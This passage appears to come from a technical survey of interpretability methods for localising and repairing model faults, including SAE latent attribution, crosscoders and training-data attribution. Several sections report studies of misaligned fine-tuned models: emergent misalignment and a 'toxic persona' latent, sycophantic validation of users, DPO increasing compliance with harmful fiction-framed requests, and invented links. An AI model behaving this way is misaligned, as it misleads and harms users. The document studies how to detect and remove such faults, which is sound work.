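The bank's engineers can inspect the model through its latents, neurons, circuits and written descriptions. But a dictionary may contain 65,536 latents, and probably only a few matter for the wrongful declines. Localisation means identifying the smallest internal part that can be changed to remove a given failure.

The change also has to leave similar correct cases alone. Zeroing the residual stream halfway up the model would stop the wrongful declines, but only because the model could no longer process any form. There isn't always a single smallest part to change. If the decline needs two latents together, changing either one removes it, so the engineers have two equally good answers. They have to change both if either latent is enough to cause the decline by itself.

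Detecting a failure is easier than localising it, because a detector can use any signal that accompanies the failure. Most of the bank's wrongful declines involve one town, so a probe trained to predict them might learn to recognise the town's name. Its warnings would be useful to the branch there. But if the model's decision depends on the colons, ablating a latent for the town wouldn't reverse any of the declines.

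### Finding suspects

A typical search goes as follows.

1. Collect failing and normal cases that are otherwise alike. The bank can take applications that the model declines with colons and approves with bars.
2. Rank the model's units by how much they differ between the two sets, or by how much they seem to contribute to the failure.
3. Read the text on which the top units are active, and check which output words they favour.
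4. Ablate each suspect on the failing cases and force it on in the normal ones, with random units as a control.
5. Repeat the intervention on new cases that played no part in the ranking.

Pairing the cases removes most of the irrelevant units before anyone has to inspect them. For example, a latent for low income is about equally active on both versions of a form, so the comparison rules it out. Many failures can't be paired by neatly retyping the input, but we can sometimes compare a chatbot's good and bad sampled answers to the same prompt, or a robot's successes and failures from similar starting positions.

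New cases matter because a dictionary has so many latents that some will match the first cases by chance. Suppose the engineers have ten pairs of forms, and each irrelevant latent is equally likely to be more active on either form. By chance, about 64 of the 65,536 latents would be more active on the old form in all ten pairs. Another ten pairs would probably eliminate all 64. The new pairs should also come from other branches, in case a latent responds to something peculiar to the town.

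SHIFT followed roughly this procedure, with a person judging the ranked latents. Attribution graphs add the links between latents. In the language-switching case, the researchers found a suspected cause from written descriptions instead of a ranking.

### Ranking by activity or by effect

The simplest way to rank latents is by the difference in their activity between failing and normal cases. The main alternative is attribution, which multiplies that difference by the gradient of $d$, the logit for "decline" minus the logit for "approve". The two methods can rank different latents first.

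| Latent | Difference in activity | Gradient of $d$ | Difference × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "fields separated by colons" | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B, "borrower in arrears" | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

Latent A differs between the two sets by more than six times as much as latent B, but the output hardly depends on A, so B's estimated effect is about three times as large. If A is in an earlier layer than B, A's gradient already includes its effect through B, so A's small estimated effect suggests that most of the increase in B comes from somewhere else.

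The activity ranking is still useful when nobody can express the failure as a single number, because a gradient can't be computed without one. It also avoids the errors that gradients can introduce. Suppose $d$ is 7, so the model declines with a probability of 0.999, and one latent contributes 8 to $d$ while everything else contributes −1. Removing that latent would lower the probability to 0.27. But the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) is almost flat at 0.999, so the gradient gives an estimate of only 0.007 for the increase in loss, when the true increase is 1.31. Measuring the effect on $d$ itself avoids the problem in this case.

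### Debugging misaligned completions at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers had previously looked for the cause of a fault by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. They picked the latents whose activity had changed most and steered the model with each one, and this method found latents for personas. Dupre la Tour and Mossing pointed out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025) that the latents that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour. The method also requires two closely related models, only one of which has the fault.

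Their alternative needs one model that sometimes behaves badly and sometimes well on the same prompt. Let $L$ be the model's loss on one completion, $a$ its activation at a position in the prompt, and $g$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$. If $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, the score of a latent with direction $d_i$ is

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

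This estimates how much less likely the completion would become if the researchers reset the activation along $d_i$ to its average. They compute the score for a bad completion and a good one, subtract, and average over the prompt's positions and over many pairs. Since both completions follow the same prompt, the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_i^{\text{bad}} - \delta_i^{\text{good}} = \big((g_{\text{good}} - g_{\text{bad}}) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

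A latent therefore ranks highly if its direction is unusually strong on the prompt and favours the bad completion over the good one. Comparing activity on the prompt would find nothing here, because that activity is the same for both completions.

For simplicity, the formula uses the overlap between the activation and the latent's direction instead of the latent's actual strength. Directions in a dictionary overlap, so an inactive latent can still get some credit.

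Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two faulty models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and become more broadly misaligned, like the models Betley and colleagues studied. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the health model and 148 from the other, and took the top 100 latents under each ranking. The activity ranking compared the faulty model with a separate, well-behaved one.

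They then steered with each latent, suppressing it in the faulty model or adding it to the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the results. In both cases, the attribution ranking contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. For the health model, the top latents favoured words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

The same latent ranked first for both models. Of all the latents tested, it also had the strongest effect in causing either fault in a well-behaved model, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The text that activated it most was political argument and emotional public commentary, but steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary writing. The researchers named it the "provocative" latent. Someone who read only the activating passages might have dismissed it as a latent for politics.

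The attribution ranking looks like the better way to find candidates, but the experiment changed two things at once. The attribution ranking used gradients and compared completions from one model, while the other ranking used no gradients and compared activity in two models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the closer pairing. The 53% and 40% figures come from adding the latent to a model that didn't have the fault, so they show that the latent can produce the behaviour, but not how much of the faulty model's behaviour would remain without it.

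### The horse classifier and the source tag

Researchers were grouping a classifier's decisions to find hidden faults before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as its competitors. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset had a source tag in a corner, and the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out made the evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

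This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image patches, rather than a neural network. Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network trained for the same task. The method works on both kinds of model, however, because it uses only heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to an answer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model. The method divides each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get relevances of 6 and 2. The pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

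The researchers then shrank the heatmaps to a common size and grouped similar ones by spectral clustering. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that this method treats each heatmap as a point in a network and links it to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar heatmaps. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links indicate the number of well-separated groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group instead of thousands of heatmaps.

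The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so this result mainly confirmed that the clustering worked.

The clustering also revealed a fault in the network that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. The padding on aeroplane images was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

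Heatmaps can miss some faults. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives the example of sensitivity to geometric transformations, which no single patch of pixels would reveal. A heatmap also gives only a location in the picture, so a person has to work out what the model is using there.

Later tools look for concepts inside the model. For example, *BlueGlass* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to an object detector and found a latent that was strongly active on hands, apparently a spurious cue. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) places each unit in a space of meanings taken from another model, so that engineers can search for units by concept, and traces suspicious units to the training images associated with them. Engineers can then ablate a latent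 as well as investigate the part of the image that a heatmap highlights.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to identify spurious concepts automatically. They trained cross-layer transcoders on vision transformers and looked for concepts that were strongly linked to a class but rarely active together with it. This picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which agrees with earlier work.

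The rule depends heavily on the images researchers use to apply it. A cue that appears with the class in nearly all of them looks like a genuine cause, so Chen and colleagues combined images from three datasets.

### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024, the research organisation Transluce investigated why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Its tool, Monitor, selects neurons that seem important for an answer and groups those with similar written descriptions. In a talk that December, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt reported that these descriptions are at least as good as those people write.

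The groups included neurons for the September 11 attacks and neurons for Bible verses. When the researchers switched off such neurons, the model answered correctly. The explanation is appealing because 9/11 comes after 9/8 as dates, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) explains the same error in the same model differently. The model was always wrong in a question-and-answer format and always right in a simpler one. When Sandoval pasted whole layers from the simpler format into the question-and-answer run, the model produced strings such as "://://". Pasting in only the attention output of layer 10 gave the correct answer, and the reverse swap caused the error.

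Sandoval reports that any eight even-numbered attention heads in that layer are enough for the repair, while no set of odd-numbered heads works. This is hard to believe as a general principle, because head numbering is largely arbitrary and heads can be reordered without changing what a transformer computes. The evidence is also narrower than the 1,000 trials per condition suggest, because the model ran at temperature zero, which normally gives the same answer every time. Of five pairs of numbers, two produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked on only one of them.

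The explanation based on dates and verses also doesn't fit those five pairs well. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, although 8.12 could also be a date or a verse. An association specific to September 11 would explain this, but not the error on 10.9 and 10.11.

The two accounts could describe different parts of one mechanism. The prompt's format might change what information attention moves forward, and the neurons for dates and verses might then favour the wrong number. Measuring those neurons in both formats could test this. If they were equally active when the model answered correctly, they couldn't explain the difference between the formats, even though switching them off repairs the answer.

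### Failures of robot policies

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. When the gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to distinguish these two causes. If the latent for "gripper about to close" is active while the latent for "gripper near bowl" is not, the paper's system reports premature closing.

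The dictionaries were trained without labels, but labels were used to name the latents. A latent kept a name such as "bowl grasped" only if the description was true at least 90% of the time when the latent was active, including on attempts not used to choose the name. A linear model then learned from successful and failed attempts when to raise an alarm. Because the model is linear, its score splits exactly into contributions from the named latents.

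The named latents detected failures about as well as the full activations did. On a policy called π0.5, the AUROC was 0.991 for the named latents and 0.988 for the full activations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The named latents raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6% for the full activations, and typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25.

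Explaining the failures was much harder. The system identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases on another policy, OpenVLA, and in about a third of cases on π0.5. A simple mechanical rule using the same record of latents did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list of concepts, which didn't cover enough stages of the tasks.

The researchers also forced latents to high values while the robot was moving. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. On π0.5, it reliably had the opposite effect. Raising a latent whose activity predicted movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, so an engineer who relied on the latent's name alone would have made the robot move the wrong way.

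These experiments show that the latents affect movement, but not that the latents named in an alarm caused the failure. Testing that would require replaying a failing attempt with the suspected latent changed and seeing whether the robot succeeds.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, asked whether a warning comes early enough to be useful. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded 51.6% of the time. For failed attempts, they restored the simulation to saved moments and let OpenVLA try again from each. They used these retries to estimate the point of no return, after which OpenVLA could succeed at most 10% of the time.

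Before that point, a predictor using latents had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for one using raw activations, although the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably. With a low alarm threshold, the predictor using latents caught 88% of failures in time but raised an alarm on 64% of successful attempts. A high threshold reduced false alarms to 14% of successful attempts, but the predictor then caught only 33% of failures in time.

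Rogers and colleagues then looked for individual latents that accompany failure. Of the 30 attempts on which latent 480 was most active, 29 failed. The latent was active when the robot had almost stopped moving near the object it was supposed to pick up. In the attempts where the latent's activity was strongest, that activity rose after the robot reached a moka pot and failed to carry the pot to the stove.

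Such a latent may represent the result of a failure instead of its cause. Task difficulty also makes these counts look more impressive than they are. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so we would expect a latent that merely detected this task to accompany about 26 failures in 30 attempts. This explanation is less likely for latent 480, whose top attempts came from four tasks, but other latents on the list may do little more than detect a hard task.

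To find possible causes, the researchers picked the period when each latent's activity rose most and had another model describe the video. The descriptions predicted the latents' activity on new clips with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. One description did worse than chance, at 0.42. Rogers and colleagues didn't change any of the latents, so the descriptions are only candidate explanations.

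### Causes that resist isolation

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a cause if other units compensate. Agarwal and colleagues found this when they removed the "minus" direction from the layers that wrote wrong signs. In Qwen-2.5-72B, removing it from any single layer had almost no effect on determinants. Removing it from five layers together reduced the wrong sign's lead by 2.52 logits, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers did. If each layer had added a fixed share, removing the direction from one layer would have reduced the lead by about 0.5 logits on average.

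The number of runs needed to search for such groups grows quickly. With 100 suspect latents, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The bank's engineers could instead ablate all 100 at once and, if the wrongful declines stop, restore the latents in batches until the declines return. This takes far fewer runs to find a set that matters, though the set may depend on the order in which the latents are restored.

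A failure can also be spread so widely that even a large group of layers doesn't explain it. In Phi-4, ablating all sixteen layers from 24 to 39 reduced the lead on determinants by only 1.28 logits, against a typical margin of 17.8. Switching off the contributions of the fifteen layers with the most credit was hardly more effective.

Sometimes the failing cases contain nothing distinctive to repair. Agarwal and colleagues replaced activations in failing runs with averages from correct runs, and this fixed almost none of the errors. Replacing activations in correct runs with averages from failing runs broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral-Small. The layers that always pushed the output towards a minus had much the same activations whether the minus was right or wrong. Qwen also had a later layer that counteracted this push when the answer was plus, and its errors occurred when that layer's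 effect was too weak. An engineer who looked only for a unit that was unusually active on errors would miss this kind of fault.

An edit that removes a failure may still do more harm than good overall. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of birds in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. They compared the circuits for the two backgrounds and ablated the concepts that the circuits did not share. Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%, while ablating randomly chosen active concepts lowered it to 22%. But accuracy on landbirds in front of land fell from 98% to 95%.

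If these were the only two kinds of picture, the edit would improve overall accuracy only when waterbirds made up more than about 12% of them. If 5% were waterbirds, it would reduce accuracy from 95.5% to 93.8%. The bank's old forms may be similarly rare, so a repair that corrects the decisions for most of their solvent applicants could still cause more mistakes on ordinary forms than it fixes.

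## From a change in behaviour to the training that caused it

Ablating a latent may stop the bank's wrongful declines, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to penalize applicants for old forms. If the bank retrains the model on the same loan records, the fault will probably return, so the engineers also need to find which part of the training caused it.

A good start is to compare the faulty model with an earlier version. Suppose the bank took a general language model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its loan records. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues expect its effects to be limited (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). The earlier studies they cite suggest that it mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. If so, most of the two networks will match, and the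 engineers can concentrate on the parts that differ.

Each neuron keeps the same position in the network during fine-tuning, so Shone and Dunlap could compare neurons one by one before and after. Latents are harder to compare because separately trained dictionaries often don't match, so the engineers need a single dictionary that works for both models.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder fitted to two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the encoder takes in both activations at the same layer and token. It computes one strength $f_j$ for each latent. But each latent has two decoder vectors, one for each model:

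$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here "base" is the original model and "chat" is the version fine-tuned for conversation. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, $\lambda \sum_j f_j\,(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$.

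If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base vector is no help in reconstruction and shrinks towards zero. Researchers therefore sort the latents by the relative length of their two vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A latent with equal base and chat vectors scores 0.5, and one with no base vector scores 1. Minder and colleagues call latents that score above 0.9 "chat-only". These are the obvious candidates for explaining any behaviour that appeared during fine-tuning.

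### When an old concept looks new

The sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look as if fine-tuning had created it. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda = 1$. For a latent with $f = 1$, the best base length $\ell$ minimises $(0.4 - \ell)^2 + \ell$, which gives 0 because $\ell$ can't be negative. The best chat length is 0.5. The crosscoder therefore gives this latent a $\Delta$ of 1, even though the base model already had the concept at 40% of its strength in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

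Latent decoupling is a different error with the same result. A concept that both models represent equally could have one shared latent, or two latents that are active together, one with only a base vector and one with only a chat vector. The penalty is $1 + 1$ either way, so training doesn't favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

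To detect both errors, they take a latent's chat vector and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The shrunken latent above would have a ratio of 0.4. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error shows shrinkage, and doing so on its reconstruction shows decoupling.

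In a comparison of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed these tests. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK did much better. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the vectors' lengths. It also limits how many latents can be active, so splitting a concept into two latents uses two of the available places.

The researchers also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They added latents' chat vectors to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. Near the start of a response, the half of the top BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, $\Delta$ did not distinguish the important latents from the others.

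Over full responses, even the entire dictionary closed only 59% of the gap. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of it, so an important change may not appear among the latents.

The chat-only latents that survive are often easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own feelings. But Minder and colleagues can't tell whether fine-tuning created such a latent or changed which inputs activate an existing one.

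Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe other changes that are easy to miss. They used crosscoders to follow features in an image model as it learned one task after another. Further training can rotate a feature's direction without changing its length, so $\Delta$ would stay at 0.5. It can also leave a feature intact while later layers stop reading it correctly. The bank's fault could easily be the second kind of change. The general model almost certainly had a latent for colons already, and fine-tuning may have added only a link from it to "financial risk". A crosscoder at the colon latent's layer would then show nothing new.

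### The toxic persona

Comparing versions has worked best on the misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by training GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) first showed that the training data did not have to be code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, whichever field they came from. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Training on the correct answers had no such effect.

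To find out what had changed, they used one ordinary sparse autoencoder for both versions, with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning, and steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

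The most powerful of these latents ranked tenth. In pretraining text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active when users try to get round the model's rules by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

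The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A malicious or sarcastic character is likely to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character is an easy way to fit the new training data, but it also brings out the character's other habits. This explanation is consistent with the steering results and with the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after the researchers had rewarded the model for bad answers.

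The latent's activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the misalignment test detected anything. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. However, the researchers already knew which latent to watch, because they had selected it using misaligned models. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic latents were in the top 100. Someone who didn't know what fault to look for would have had to recognise these four among the top 100.

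Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after only 35 steps of further training on secure code, about 120 examples. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on good examples from another field therefore mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading beyond code, but did less to correct the insecure code itself.

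The repair didn't use the latent, and a developer could have tried it without knowing about personas. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the case was favourable, because they knew the fault in advance, could trigger it easily, and were comparing versions separated by only a short period of training.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Short, narrow fine-tuning also leaves a mark that is much easier to find than a persona. In a second study, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning. They looked only at the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the difference in activations at each position:

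$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right]$$

Although the text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, this average usually revealed the fine-tuning's subject when the researchers converted it into words or used it for steering. Steering a model trained on false rules for baking cakes made it answer an unrelated request with a cake recipe. Another model had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and converting its difference into words gave words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

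An agent running on GPT-5 used this information to try to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, with 50 questions.

The likely reason is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by favouring cake-related text in every context. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of the three models tested, it also got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the subject. However, the models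 also learned the intended false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. This is a problem for much of the evidence on finding faults, because researchers usually test their methods on narrowly trained model organisms. For example, Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered secret words from activation differences in models trained to conceal them, but some of that success may come from the same constant shift in activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares faults added after ordinary preference training with faults mixed into that training, where altered examples made up about 1–2% of the data. It concludes that the training method strongly affects how readable a fault is.

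The trace would not help the bank much either. The bank's fine-tuning data are all loan applications, so the average difference would probably give words like "loan" and "applicant", and the engineers already know the data are about loans. The fault lies in how colons relate to defaults in the records, which a single average direction is unlikely to show.

### Searching the training data

The engineers can also look for the fault directly in the data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run documents through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which latents are active anywhere in each one. The reader doesn't have to be the model that was trained on the documents. Each latent is labelled with a concept, and two datasets are compared by the share of documents in which each latent is active. Asking a language model to describe how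 the datasets differ cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

The same lists reveal concepts that occur together more than they should. If $p(i)$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active, the measure is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

The measure is 0 for independent concepts and 1 for concepts that always appear together. Suppose that of 1,000 loan records, 50 use the old form, 100 report a default, and 40 do both. If the two were independent, we would expect 5 records with both, and the measure comes to 0.65. Jiang and colleagues keep pairs that score highly but have dissimilar descriptions, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". The pair "colon-separated fields" and "default" would stand out, but the town's name paired with "default" would have exactly the same score.

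In a more realistic search, Jiang and colleagues examined the data used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model. They found that a particular format of mathematics problem was correlated with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and that giving the finished model problems in this format made it produce the phrase.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

A model won't necessarily learn a pattern found in its training data. Checking whether it did requires the data, the training recipe and the model at each stage, and most companies publish none of these. Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes all three for its Olmo models, and in September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used them to trace faults.

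In preference training, each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such examples. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how DPO on Dolci would change Llama-3.1-8B before they ran the training.

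They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model as it was before DPO and ran both responses in each pair through it. They grouped latents that tend to be active together and grouped pairs whose responses involve similar concepts. For each group of pairs $B$ and group of latents $R$, the prediction is

$$\Delta_{B,R} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_{i,R}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_{i,R}]$$

where $u_{i,R}$ is how much more often the latents in $R$ are active on the chosen response than on the rejected one. Suppose that, on requests presented as crime fiction, latents for refusing have an average $u$ of −0.30, against −0.02 elsewhere. Then $\Delta$ is −0.28, and DPO should make refusals less common on such requests. Subtracting the average elsewhere removes effects that apply to the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

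After training, the researchers compared the predictions with the actual changes in the model's responses. Predictions for broad groups of prompts explained 90% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. These results are good, but they are less surprising given that the test prompts came from Dolci itself and DPO is designed to move responses towards the chosen ones.

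The individual discoveries are more useful. In some pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request presented as fiction while the rejected response refused, and DPO did make the model comply more often. *Where do LLM values come from* separately found that DPO made an Olmo model less safe after earlier stages had made it safer. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes three other changes. The model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, gave invented links on sensitive topics, and enthusiastically wrote fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour nobody would have thought to test for.

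### Targeted fixes

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop the model learning an unwanted concept:

- remove the examples, or the individual tokens, that express it;
- add an instruction asking for the concept during training, so that the model attributes it to the instruction, and drop the instruction afterwards;
- steer the model towards the concept during training, which leaves the weights less reason to move that way;
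- subtract a score for the concept from the reward, so that $r' = r - \lambda s$.

As a check, they altered 5% of the training examples so that the chosen responses talked about goblins. The model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses, and the fixes reduced this substantially.

On the real safety problem, subtracting a score was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. This held for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The added instruction did not consistently help.

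Faults tied to particular prompts were much harder to fix. Of four such faults, only the invented links showed a statistically significant drop, and Goodfire calls that fix partial. The model kept producing fan fiction after the researchers filtered out the matching examples. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in data from an earlier training stage. The preference pairs had strengthened a tendency that the model probably already had.

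Fixes that targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually reduced the model's use of tables and emoji as well. Using sparse autoencoder latents to identify the habit caused fewer of these side effects than most other methods, but also reduced the habit itself less.

### Retraining without the suspected examples

A latent that rose during training may be a by-product, and examples that resemble a fault may have had no influence on it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) illustrates the second possibility. It looks for directions in the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Political content made up roughly 2–4% of an OLMo model's fine-tuning data, yet none of the directions found matched it. The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain from the same starting point, and see whether the fault is gone.

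Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri, reports such a test. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests, such as one to write false information about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Xiao and Aranguri ran the earlier model on both its own refusal and the later model's answer, and subtracted the refusal's activations from the answer's. For each training pair, they likewise subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched that of the first.

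Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, with no loss on the tests of other abilities. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, while a language-model judge cost $500 and worked less well. Leaving out all data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses reduced harmful answers by 84%.

They also swapped the accepted and rejected labels on the top pairs, which reduced harmful answers by 78%. Swapping the labels gives weaker evidence about the cause than removing the pairs, because the swapped pairs train the model to refuse and could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs had not contributed to them.

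In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to repeat this kind of success on a wider range of behaviours. They trained a small add-on to an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and chose seven resulting habits, including using bold text, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random, and only refusal responded clearly. Stripping the bold marks from every training example did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

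The ranking methods themselves had some use. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and removed half of the mixture.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence estimates from gradients | 4,249 | 12.2% |
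| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing data at random also reduced the fault, so without the random row the gradient method would look considerably more useful than it was. That method estimates the effect of each example without retraining, but the random result is a reason to confirm such estimates by retraining at least once. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that uses the same family of techniques, called influence functions, to trace a model's social reasoning to its training documents.

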